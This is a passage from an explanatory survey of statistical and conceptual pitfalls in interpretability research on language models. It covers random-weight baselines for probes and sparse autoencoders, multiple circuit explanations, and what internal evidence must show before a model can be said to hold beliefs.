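In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. This happened because a scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, and the analysis tested each one separately. With 10,000 cubes and a 5% chance of a false positive in each, about 500 would seem to respond by chance. The simplest correction is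 to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on a neural network. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing. Some directions in its activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

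Correcting for the number of tests removes weak correlations like these. It doesn't help when a probe does far better than chance on a random network, which can happen because random layers scramble their input without erasing it. If "dreadful" and "wonderful" enter the network as different vectors, they usually come out as different vectors, and a probe can learn which is which. A fairer comparison is therefore between the trained network and copies of it with random weights. Researchers train the same probe on B such copies and calculate

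$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network}}{B + 1}$$

If 7 of 100 copies score at least as well, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Twenty copies are just enough to get below that threshold, since the smallest possible p is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applies this test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random copies each:

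| What the probe predicts | Compared with a simple guess | Compared with random copies |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (BERT) | Every layer does much better | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech (BERT) | Every layer does better | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude from place names (Pythia-160m) | Even the token table does much better | The final layers are significantly better |

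BERT may have learned something about sentiment, since its later layers showed a growing advantage over the random copies. The early layers contain plenty of information about parts of speech, but most of it was already in the token table. For place names, a probe on the token table alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to about 38% after random layers and stayed higher than that after trained layers. Someone who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited all of this information to the model's computation.

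Researchers can choose other controls depending on what they want to rule out. Keeping the token table and randomising the layers, as in the place-name test, shows what the layers add. Shuffling the labels, much like the control tasks for probes, shows what the probe can memorise. A partly trained checkpoint shows what later training contributed. Most of these controls take little compute even for large models, because they don't require retraining.

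### Readable features in random networks

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have the same problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on open Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model described the feature based on passages that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in other passages activated it.

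In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. They were nearly useless only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. This is probably because a feature can be easy to describe if it responds to a single word. Heap and colleagues suspect that random layers preserve or even strengthen the sparse structure that text already has.

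However, Heap and colleagues found that features from the trained and random models differed in how many different tokens activated them. In trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract things. In the random copies, features at every depth responded to only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues also cite a study in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing transformers than in random ones. SAEs may therefore find learned features, but a good description score is not evidence that a particular feature was learned.

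Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs recover known features. They made artificial activations with 100 entries, each by adding together an average of 20 of 3,200 known directions. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with the correct number of features and the correct average number active.

When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all of them the most common ones, and the best recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, the best SAE recovered 99.9%, while another found 3 of the 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variation. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well while finding almost none of the true features. The artificial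 data may be harder or easier than real activations, but they satisfy the superposition hypothesis by design, and that hypothesis is the main reason for using SAEs.

On real activations, mostly from the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which the encoder or decoder directions were fixed at random values or had to stay near them. The random versions scored almost as well:

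| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Versions with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to what the model says | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These versions could still learn a good deal. One of them let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more, and a direction within that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 to the feature it is meant to match. The comparison is still evidence against the four measures, because an SAE with much less freedom to learn should do clearly worse on any measure that detects correct features.

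The last row matters most for the experiments in earlier sections because it shows that even an intervention can succeed with partly random features. Luck is a less likely explanation when swapping "Texas" features for "California" features produces "Sacramento", because the researchers predicted that specific answer. Repeating the swap with partly random features would show how likely that result is by chance.

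### Eighty-five circuits for one function

A result can pass all these controls and still be one of many that fit. A statistical model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable, that is, whether only one explanation meets the stated criteria. They used networks small enough for a computer to check nearly every possibility.

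Their main example learned XOR ("exclusive or"), whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler steps:

| Input A | Input B | A or B | A and B | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network could use either of two different algorithms to output 1 when exactly one of A and B is true. It could compute "A or B" and "A and B", then answer 1 if the first is true and the second is false. It could instead compute "A but not B" and "B but not A", then answer 1 if either is true.

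The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits, as Wang and colleagues did in GPT-2 small. They tried removing every possible combination of neurons and connections and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly.

They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logical step. Suppose a neuron's value is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes "A or B" if any value above 0.25 counts as "true", but "A and B" if only values above 0.75 do. Both readings fit the neuron's values, and the choice between them affects how researchers can read the neurons it feeds. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each.

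The second search started from algorithms, as causal abstraction does. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could implement, and tested two candidate algorithms in detail. For each, they looked for groups of neurons that could represent its intermediate steps and scored them by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. They found 159 matches with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm. A researcher who tested only one of the two would have found a perfect match and might not have looked for another algorithm.

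As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% did in the second. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

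These are toy networks. Somewhat encouragingly, those that learned several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Large language models do far more than four things but also have far more parts, and Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models needs to show why.

The circuit search also used a weak test, because a circuit only had to give the right answers by itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an even smaller example. Suppose a network copies its input X to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Three circuits reproduce its output perfectly: A alone, B alone, and both together. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A alone and B alone are equally small, and each leaves out half of what the network does.

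If researchers set neuron A to 1 when the input is 0, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit with B alone predicts 0 because it doesn't include A. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with A alone in the same way, so these two extra interventions leave the circuit with both neurons as the only explanation. In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions would separate the candidates, and the second search on the XOR network shows that many can remain even after swaps.

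### Mapping any network to any algorithm

Researchers usually limit distributed alignment search to linear transformations of the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this limit, the method can match any network that does a task to any algorithm for that task.

The proof makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as strings of text can.
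2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network does the task correctly.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If no two inputs share the same activations, then the activations identify the whole input, and a flexible enough conversion can calculate anything from it. In the earlier example, (2+3)×4, the network might never add 2 and 3 as a separate step. The conversion can still identify the prompt from its activations, calculate that the sum is 5, and write 5 in a coordinate of its own. A researcher then replaces the 5 with a 7 from another prompt. By the third assumption, some activations would make the later layers answer 28. The conversion can turn the changed coordinates into those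 activations, so the network passes the test even though the conversion did the addition.

Such a conversion would have to contain detailed knowledge of the network and of every input, so training might not find it even if it exists. Sutter and colleagues tested this by trying to learn such conversions for the indirect-object task, using an algorithm that first checks the order of the names. With a non-linear conversion, the algorithm perfectly matched randomly initialised Pythia models of every size they tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Those models can't do the task, so the fifth assumption wasn't necessary in practice.

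In another experiment, a small network was given two pairs of inputs and had to decide whether the inputs were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear conversions, the match to two of the algorithms became much worse in the third layer, which seemed to show that the network stopped keeping the relevant steps separate there. The match was nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear conversions, so this apparent finding disappeared.

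### Three replies

One reply is to allow only linear conversions. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear matches improved roughly in step with the model's ability during training, whereas a powerful non-linear conversion gave nearly perfect matches from the start. This makes the linear results look more trustworthy, though Sutter and colleagues admit they can't justify that intuition formally. Linear conversions also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task. A linear search could also miss anything the model represents non-linearly. The restriction doesn't guarantee a single explanation either, because Méloux and colleagues found their 159 matches without any change of coordinates.

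Another reply is to test explanations on inputs that weren't used to find them. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear conversions did badly on the new names. The conversions had apparently learned something about particular names instead of a general way to read the network. Ordinary test data hadn't exposed this because it contained the same names as the training data. A useful test therefore needs inputs that differ in a way that matters to the hypothesis. Gao and colleagues' prediction that a long list would make their model leave out a closing bracket was a good test for this reason.

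*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition that would apply this standard to strong mathematical models. Each entry receives an olympiad-level problem and a model that solves it, and must predict whether the model would still succeed on altered versions of the problem, such as a geometry question with different side lengths. The planned collection has 180 problems, 30 of which stay private for the final test.

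The organisers tried two simple methods with an 8-billion-parameter model, on a task where guessing would be right half the time. A probe on the model's activations was right 58% of the time (±7.5 points), barely distinguishable from guessing. A classifier using signals of the model's confidence while it reasoned was right 69% of the time (±10 points). A high score wouldn't by itself explain how the model solves the problems, because confidence can predict success for many reasons. But an explanation of the model's method should improve such predictions, and if it doesn't, it probably leaves out something important.

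The remaining reply is to accept that several explanations can be good for different purposes. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that describe the world in different terms and make identical predictions. Someone who wants to predict or control a model may likewise not care which of two equally successful explanations is true. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* develops this view by asking researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. The error of an explanation e is then

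$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[D\big(\text{network's answer to } q,\ \text{explanation's answer to } q\big)\right]$$

where q is a question, such as "what would the network output if this neuron were 1?", D measures the difference between the two answers, and $\mathbb{E}_q$ is the average over the chosen questions. Interchange intervention accuracy is one minus this error when the questions are swaps. If several explanations have the lowest error, researchers should report all of them instead of picking one.

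The formula also separates two causes of the problem. One is that researchers allow too many kinds of explanation, as Sutter and colleagues did on purpose, and the remedy is to allow fewer. The other is that the network has several routes to the same answer, in which case researchers need to ask more questions. Asking fewer questions never helps, because wrong explanations then fit more easily.

Accepting several explanations is reasonable if the aim is to control a network, but less satisfactory if the aim is to show that it uses a particular process. Two explanations of how a network computes XOR that disagree about the intermediate steps can't both be right about those steps. A claim that the network uses a particular step may still be safe if every explanation that passes the tests includes that step.

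### How much researchers have explained

Published figures for coverage measure different things, and researchers have obtained the most complete explanations only for the smallest models:

| Study and date | Model | How much the explanation covers | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | GPT-2 small | One task; the circuit keeps 87% of the preference for the right name | Researchers traced 26 heads by patching |
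| Nanda and colleagues, 2023 | One-layer transformer | Modular addition; formulas replace 433 of 512 neurons with almost no change in loss | Researchers worked out the algorithm by hand |
| Ameisen and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts tried | People labelled and grouped features for each prompt |
| Ameisen and colleagues, 2025 | An 18-layer model | The replacement model picks the same next token in about half of cases | None for this measurement |
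| Bushnaq and colleagues, 2026 | 67-million-parameter language model | The parts marked as needed predict text as well as the model did after 8 to 12% of its training | A program found the parts; people interpreted some of them |
| Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026 | Small weight-sparse transformers | Short rules for about 15% of nonzero weights in the better of two models | A language model wrote the rules |
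| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, May 2026 | Claude models up to Opus 4.6 | Descriptions that recover 60 to 80% of the variation in activations | Researchers checked important claims by other means |
| Tigges and colleagues, October 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Descriptions that predict 95% of the time whether a neuron activates, on a fairly easy test | AI agents wrote the descriptions |

Opus 4.6 is the most capable model in the table, but the work on it explains the least about how a model computes, because it describes activations without explaining how the model produced them. Nanda and colleagues explained nearly all of their model's behaviour, but the model performed only one task. Ameisen and colleagues could explain a quarter of the prompts they tried on Haiku, but they chose those prompts, so the figure doesn't measure how much of Haiku's behaviour their method can explain. Even a satisfying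 graph leaves out part of the computation.

The choice of measure can also make a large drop in performance look small. One common score divides the increase in a model's loss when reconstructions replace its activations by the increase when zeros replace them. Suppose the loss rises from 3.0 to 3.3 with reconstructions and to 9.0 with zeros. The first increase is only 5% of the second, which sounds excellent, but it means that the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by about 26%. Zeros are such a poor substitute that almost any other replacement looks good by comparison. Bushnaq and colleagues' comparison with an earlier stage of training is a stricter test and gives a better idea of how much of the model is missing.

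Errors also accumulate across an explanation. If five steps in an attribution graph each have a 90% chance of being labeled correctly, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five labels are correct is 59%. Interventions can catch some of these errors, but researchers usually test only the steps they consider most important.

Most of these studies examined a single trained model, so it is unclear how much of each explanation applies to other models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) uses attention heads that attend to the previous token as a test case. It compares nine training runs, each from a different random starting point, for each of four sizes of Pythia model. In all four sizes, the heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens of text, though somewhat earlier in the larger models.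 Their positions in the network varied much more than their timing did.

Trott concludes that researchers need to say what they expect to carry over from one model to another, whether a component's function, its position, when it appears in training, or its connections to other components. Previous-token heads are relatively likely to carry over, because almost any model that predicts text would benefit from them. There is less reason to expect another model to share the particular features Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. Trott's study examined where previous-token heads attend, but not what they copy.

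### Full reverse engineering or narrower aims

Some researchers still hope to explain entire networks. They assume that a network implements a definite algorithm, simpler than the network, and that better methods will eventually recover it. Cammarata's essay on readable neurons encouraged this hope, and parameter decomposition is an attempt to divide a whole network into understandable parts. They can point to rapid progress. In 2022, finding a circuit of 26 attention heads for one task was a major result, and by 2026 AI agents were describing neurons in a model with 35 billion parameters. They can also argue that partial explanations are least useful for safety, because a dangerous behaviour might depend on the part nobody has explained.

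Other researchers have given up on complete explanations, at least for now, and judge a method by whether it helps with a particular task, such as changing a model's behaviour or detecting a fault. This approach doesn't require a single true explanation, but it still needs controls. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs were as good as ordinary ones at making targeted changes, so success at a practical task doesn't show that a method found the right features. They also cite studies in which SAEs did poorly in practical applications.

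In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues treat complete understanding and practical usefulness as two of six directions for the field. They warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand may widen as models grow. They also say it is unclear whether current methods can handle the failures that behavioural tests miss, such as deception, and they list false confidence from partial or incorrect explanations as a risk. They note recent calls for interpretability researchers to make claims that others can reproduce and potentially prove wrong.

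The evidence so far favours narrower aims for large models than a complete explanation. Nobody has completely explained even a small general-purpose language model, and a large one can use hundreds of thousands of neurons on a single token. But many questions about a model don't require a complete explanation. To find out whether Opus 4.6 had worked out 491 before its tool returned 492, Anthropic's researchers needed reliable evidence about only a few features on one prompt.

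## What internal evidence must show to support a cognitive claim

Suppose Anthropic's researchers were right that Opus 4.6 had worked out 491 before its tool returned 492. To say the model believed the answer was 491 is a cognitive claim, one that attributes a psychological state to the model. That claim needs more evidence, because a number can appear in a model's activations without functioning as a belief.

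In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) warn against the "ascription fallacy", the mistake of inferring human-like mechanisms from human-level behaviour. Researchers can make a similar mistake with internal evidence if they give a mechanism a psychological name without showing that it does what the name implies.

### Seven steps from mechanism to mind

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) surveys philosophical theories of what makes an internal state a representation and argues that LLMs meet the main conditions. Showing that a model has a particular psychological state takes more than showing that it has representations. The seven steps below combine requirements from several authors, none of whom gives the whole list, and a cognitive claim can fail at any of them.

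1. Define the state by its functional role, meaning what normally causes it and what it does. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe how researchers list the features of a belief, desire or intention and then look for a representation that has them. They doubt that this method is enough.
2. Find a candidate representation in the network. Williams and colleagues ask researchers to distinguish its vehicle, such as a direction in activation space, from its content, which is what it represents.
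3. Show that the candidate carries that content. This requirement goes back to the philosopher Fred Dretske, who argued that a system can represent something only if it carries information about it.
4. Show that the model uses the candidate in normal operation. Jerry Fodor required representations to have causal powers, and Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, requires them to play a part in the mechanism behind the behaviour.
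5. Show that the candidate generalises. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, want a belief-like representation to work across subjects and across logically related sentences.
6. Exclude rival states that would produce the same evidence. Friedman and Duede's main objection is that researchers haven't done this for belief.
7. State the theory that links the role to the cognitive term. Goldstein and Levinstein show that people with different theories of belief can draw different conclusions from the same data.

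Carrying information is a weak requirement. Yetman measures it by mutual information, which for a representation R and a feature z is

$$I(R; z) = H(z) - H(z \mid R)$$

Here H(z) is the uncertainty about z, and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains after someone observes R. If half the statements in a set are true, the uncertainty about whether a randomly chosen one is true is 1 bit. If R gives the right answer for 90% of the true statements and 90% of the false ones, about 0.47 bits remain, so R carries about 0.53 bits. If R gave the wrong answer every time, it would carry the full bit, because reversing its answers would make them all correct. An activation can therefore carry all the information about whether a statement is true without representing truth in the way researchers assume.

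Most objects also carry information that nobody uses. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but people don't use that information to navigate. Someone who soaks up spilled milk with the map uses the map but not its information about streets. An intervention must therefore show that the model uses a representation because of its content.

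It can also be unclear what an activation represents. One that responds to text about cats might represent cats, or only the word "cat" and the words that tend to appear near it. Some critics argue that the activation can't represent cats because no cat caused it directly. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats caused the text that the model learned from. They add that a barometer reading can represent a coming storm even though neither causes the other, because a drop in air pressure causes both.

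### Four conditions for belief

Economists can find out what people believe by offering bets. Someone who would rather have a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that this doesn't work with LLMs, which can't receive the money and might not care about it. Researchers can instead look inside a model for a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false, or gives them some level of confidence, and helps determine the output.

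Herrmann and Levinstein argue that tracking truth could be a good way for a model to predict text. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproduction, and people still form true beliefs about many things. They are responding to some sceptics who see no point in looking for a representation of truth inside a model, because training teaches it to predict text and not to track truth. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that such a representation should meet, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

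Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right about statements the model should know. If beliefs help explain why a model succeeds, many of them must be true. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, where truth usually coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or believed by most Westerners.

Coherence means that the representation treats related sentences consistently. If it gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.1, and it shouldn't give "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" more than 0.9. It should also give "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same probability. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should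 add up to 1. But coherence is not enough to identify belief, because a representation of what is true in a consistent novel would also be coherent.

Uniformity means that the same way of reading the representation works for every subject. A representation would fail this requirement if higher values meant "true" for cities and "false" for numbers. Use means that the representation helps guide what the model does.

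### Truth probes and negation

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true from false statements with high accuracy. Their datasets contained sentences such as "Penguins can fly" but no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a dataset of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even for probes trained partly on other negated sentences. The probes had learned something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences.

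*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows that how well a truth probe generalises to negated facts depends on the layer. Probes trained on simple affirmative facts separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. On negated versions of those facts, the probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always gave true statements lower scores than false ones, while probes from the middle layers generalised well.

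Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation, which *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) summarises. They found that models represent truth in two dimensions instead of one. One direction separates true from false whether or not a sentence contains "not". The other is sensitive to polarity, so it reverses when the sentence is negative. In this invented example, the general coordinate comes first and the polarity-sensitive one second:

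| Statement | Activation | Score from a probe along (1, 2) | Score from a probe along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

In the affirmative sentences, the two coordinates rise and fall together, so a probe trained only on those sentences will probably use both. Such a probe gets every negated sentence wrong, while a probe that uses only the general coordinate gets all four sentences right. If the general coordinate were 3 instead of 1, as it might be in a later layer, a probe along (3, 2) would also get all four right, which would fit the better results in the middle layers.

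The polarity-sensitive coordinate is positive both for "Paris is in France" and for "Paris is not in France", so it could indicate only that Paris and France go together. A probe that relies on this coordinate may therefore detect an association between two words rather than a representation of truth.

### Newer evidence on truth probes

Later results are more encouraging. Friedman and Duede cite Marks and Tegmark, who found that large enough models have a linear truth direction that carries over between datasets. Changing activations along it could make a model treat a false statement as true, or the reverse.

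*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths, and on several kinds of lying. It found some directions that work across many domains and others that work in only one. The similarity between two probes' directions predicted almost perfectly how well a probe trained in one domain would work in the other. But the narrow directions were better for steering the model than the general ones. This is a problem for the claim that a single representation serves as the model's beliefs, because such a representation should both work across domains and strongly influence the output.

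The same paper found that post-training, which turns a text predictor into a chatbot, changes these directions. It moves sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, further from the other types of truth. A probe that worked before post-training may therefore need retesting afterwards.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) test the four conditions most directly in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, using linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. They found strong accuracy and moderate coherence in large models. Probes trained on diverse data gave consistent directions across domains, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. The results for single heads were especially encouraging.

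This is good evidence that large models distinguish true from false statements in a fairly general way. The evidence on use is weaker, because successfully steering a model with these directions doesn't show that it normally uses them. Removing a truth representation and correctly predicting the model's resulting mistakes would be better evidence. The result on uniformity also depends on training with diverse data. A harder test would be whether a probe trained to detect truth in sentences about cities also works on arithmetic.

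### Comparing a state with its rivals

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) shows how researchers can test a proposed representation against a specific alternative. In the experiments, ordinary LLMs processed long sequences from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and produce a token at each step. "Belief state" is a technical term for the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far.

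For each sequence and layer, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict these probabilities from activations at 1,000 positions and tested it on 4,000 others. The probes succeeded, but they might also have succeeded on a model that tracked only next-token probabilities. The researchers therefore compared the probes with controls based on this and other alternatives.

Suppose states A and B both produce "x" next, but A then leads to "y" and B leads to "z". The next-token probabilities are the same in both states, so telling A from B requires more information than those probabilities contain. In Mess3, one of the processes the researchers used, belief states and next-token probabilities are linearly equivalent, so no linear probe could distinguish them. The activations showed no advantage for belief states there, which suggests that the comparison doesn't find differences where none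 exist.

A positive result would show that the model keeps track of probabilities for hidden states. Most theories of belief require more than this, so the result wouldn't show that the model has beliefs in the ordinary sense. Research on truth probes would benefit from the same kind of comparison, for example with a probe for what most people believe.

### Reading attitudes from internals

A truth probe classifies sentences that researchers give it. The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed a more ambitious programme called propositional interpretability, which explains AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes. These are attitudes such as belief, desire or doubt towards a proposition such as "Paris is in France". Friedman and Duede say the purpose is to answer practical questions about LLMs by working out what the models believe and want, as people do with each other.

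To support a claim about what a model believes or suspects, internal evidence must identify both the proposition and the model's attitude towards it. Features for Paris and France don't show that a model represents Paris as being in France. Even if it does, it might believe this, doubt it, or represent it only because a character in a story said it. Some descriptions from natural-language autoencoders express an attitude towards a proposition, such as suspicion that a scenario is artificial, but the autoencoder may have added the attitude.

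Chalmers has also suggested terms such as "quasi-belief" for discussing these states without first settling whether they are real beliefs. Such terms are useful for predicting what a model will do. But anyone who claims that a model has a quasi-belief still has to show what the quasi-belief's content is, that the model uses it, and that it isn't some other state.

### Three tiers of understanding

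Beckmann and Queloz take a similar approach to understanding, which they describe as grasping how things are connected. They distinguish three tiers and link each to a kind of mechanism:

| Tier | What the model connects | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual understanding | Different descriptions of the same thing | A feature that responds to all of them |
| State-of-the-world understanding | Separate things, as in "Michael Jordan is a basketball player" | Links between features, which the model updates as things change |
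| Principled understanding | Many facts that follow from one rule | A compact circuit that replaces memorised answers |

The modular-addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied shows principled understanding in this sense, because it replaced memorised sums with a general method. Beckmann and Queloz note that networks usually become simpler internally when they make this change.

Beckmann and Queloz's main example of conceptual understanding is a feature that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It became active for pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and for descriptions of it in several languages, and it reached its highest values only when the bridge was present. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model actively uses the feature. However,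 steering this strong provides little evidence about the feature's normal role.

Millière and Buckner's condition that a representation must be able to be wrong applies here too. A feature can be wrong only if it has a function it can fail to perform. Beckmann and Queloz cite Mollo and Millière, who argue that training gives features functions by selecting them for their effects.

The higher tiers don't replace simpler mechanisms. A model may use a general rule and several shortcuts in parallel, as Haiku did when it got from "Dallas" to "Austin" both through "Texas" and directly. Evidence that a model has a mechanism for principled understanding therefore doesn't show that this mechanism produced a particular answer, or that the model will get a harder case right, since the shortcuts may have more influence there.

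### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede argue that even a representation that meets Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions might not be a belief. It might instead be an acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman described as a state in which someone relies on a claim without necessarily believing it. For the purposes of a trial, for example, a defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent. Her acceptance guides what she does and fits with the other things she says in court, and the claim she accepts may well be true.

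Philosophers distinguish belief, which responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, from acceptance, which depends on what is at stake. A lawyer who accepts her client's innocence while defending him may stop relying on it if he asks to borrow her savings. Probes trained on lists of true and false sentences can't detect this difference, because the context never changes. A person's beliefs may also be fragmented, with different beliefs guiding them in different situations, and a single dataset wouldn't show that either.

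Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should start by studying behaviour in a wide range of contexts. For an LLM, they suggest varying its training, instructions, prompts, available tools, and how much of the conversation it can see. They compare this to research on weakly electric fish, which sense objects through the electric fields they produce. Researchers had studied the fish with signals applied to the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals are mostly communication and that prey produce narrower ones. When they tried narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

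This is a strong objection to existing probe studies, but probes could also help to answer it. Researchers could take a probe that has passed the earlier tests and use it while they change the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | If the probe reads a belief | If it reads an acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Make a mistake more costly, with the same evidence | The reading should stay about the same | The reading may change |
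| Add strong evidence against the claim, with the same stakes | The reading should change | The reading may stay the same |

Researchers would also need to check that the probe wasn't just predicting what the model was about to say. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that designing a suitable dataset would be a research project in itself. They think work on internals is part of the answer, but a smaller part than behaviour.

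The second row of the table also bears on whether a model can have beliefs. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if it can change in response to strong contrary evidence. A model's weights don't change during a conversation, but Goldstein and Levinstein reply that its activations do change when a prompt contains new information. On this view, a model could have beliefs that are active at a particular moment, even if the information stored in its weights doesn't count as belief.

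### Why behaviour leaves the process open

As with addition, different processes can produce the same behaviour. Yetman imagines Maha, who has to collect her children from school on the way home from work and has never driven that route. If she arrives home with them, she may have used a map, tried every possible road, or followed a rule such as taking every second right turn. If she arrives without them, she may still have had a good map but found the roads closed.

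The same problem affects Friedman and Duede's proposal. If a model gives the same answer whatever the stakes, it might have a stable belief, or its developers might have trained it to answer consistently. More varied tests would rule out some explanations, but they can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same results.

How well internal evidence supports a cognitive claim also depends on having a good account of the state in question. The philosopher Iwan Williams analyzed how models plan rhymes and found that other possible rhymes still influence a line after the model has apparently settled on one. He took this as a reason to doubt that the planned word is an intention like a person's, because intentions involve commitment. Friedman and Duede reply that people also choose plans that leave a Plan B available. They and Williams disagree about what an intention requires, so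 a more detailed attribution graph might not settle the matter.

### How theories of belief weigh the same data

Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, think a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour. Its internal states don't matter directly. Representationalists, such as Fodor and Dretske, think a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right causal role. The two groups can therefore disagree about a model even when they agree on all the evidence:

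| Finding | Interpretationist | Representationalist |
|---|---|---|
| The model pursues goals consistently, but researchers find no representation of truth | Evidence for beliefs | Not enough to establish beliefs |
| The model uses a representation of truth, but its behaviour changes with small changes in wording | Evidence against stable beliefs | Some evidence for beliefs, but doubt about whether the representation plays the right role |
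| The model pursues goals consistently and uses a representation of truth | Evidence for beliefs, mainly because of the behaviour | Evidence for beliefs, mainly because of the representation |

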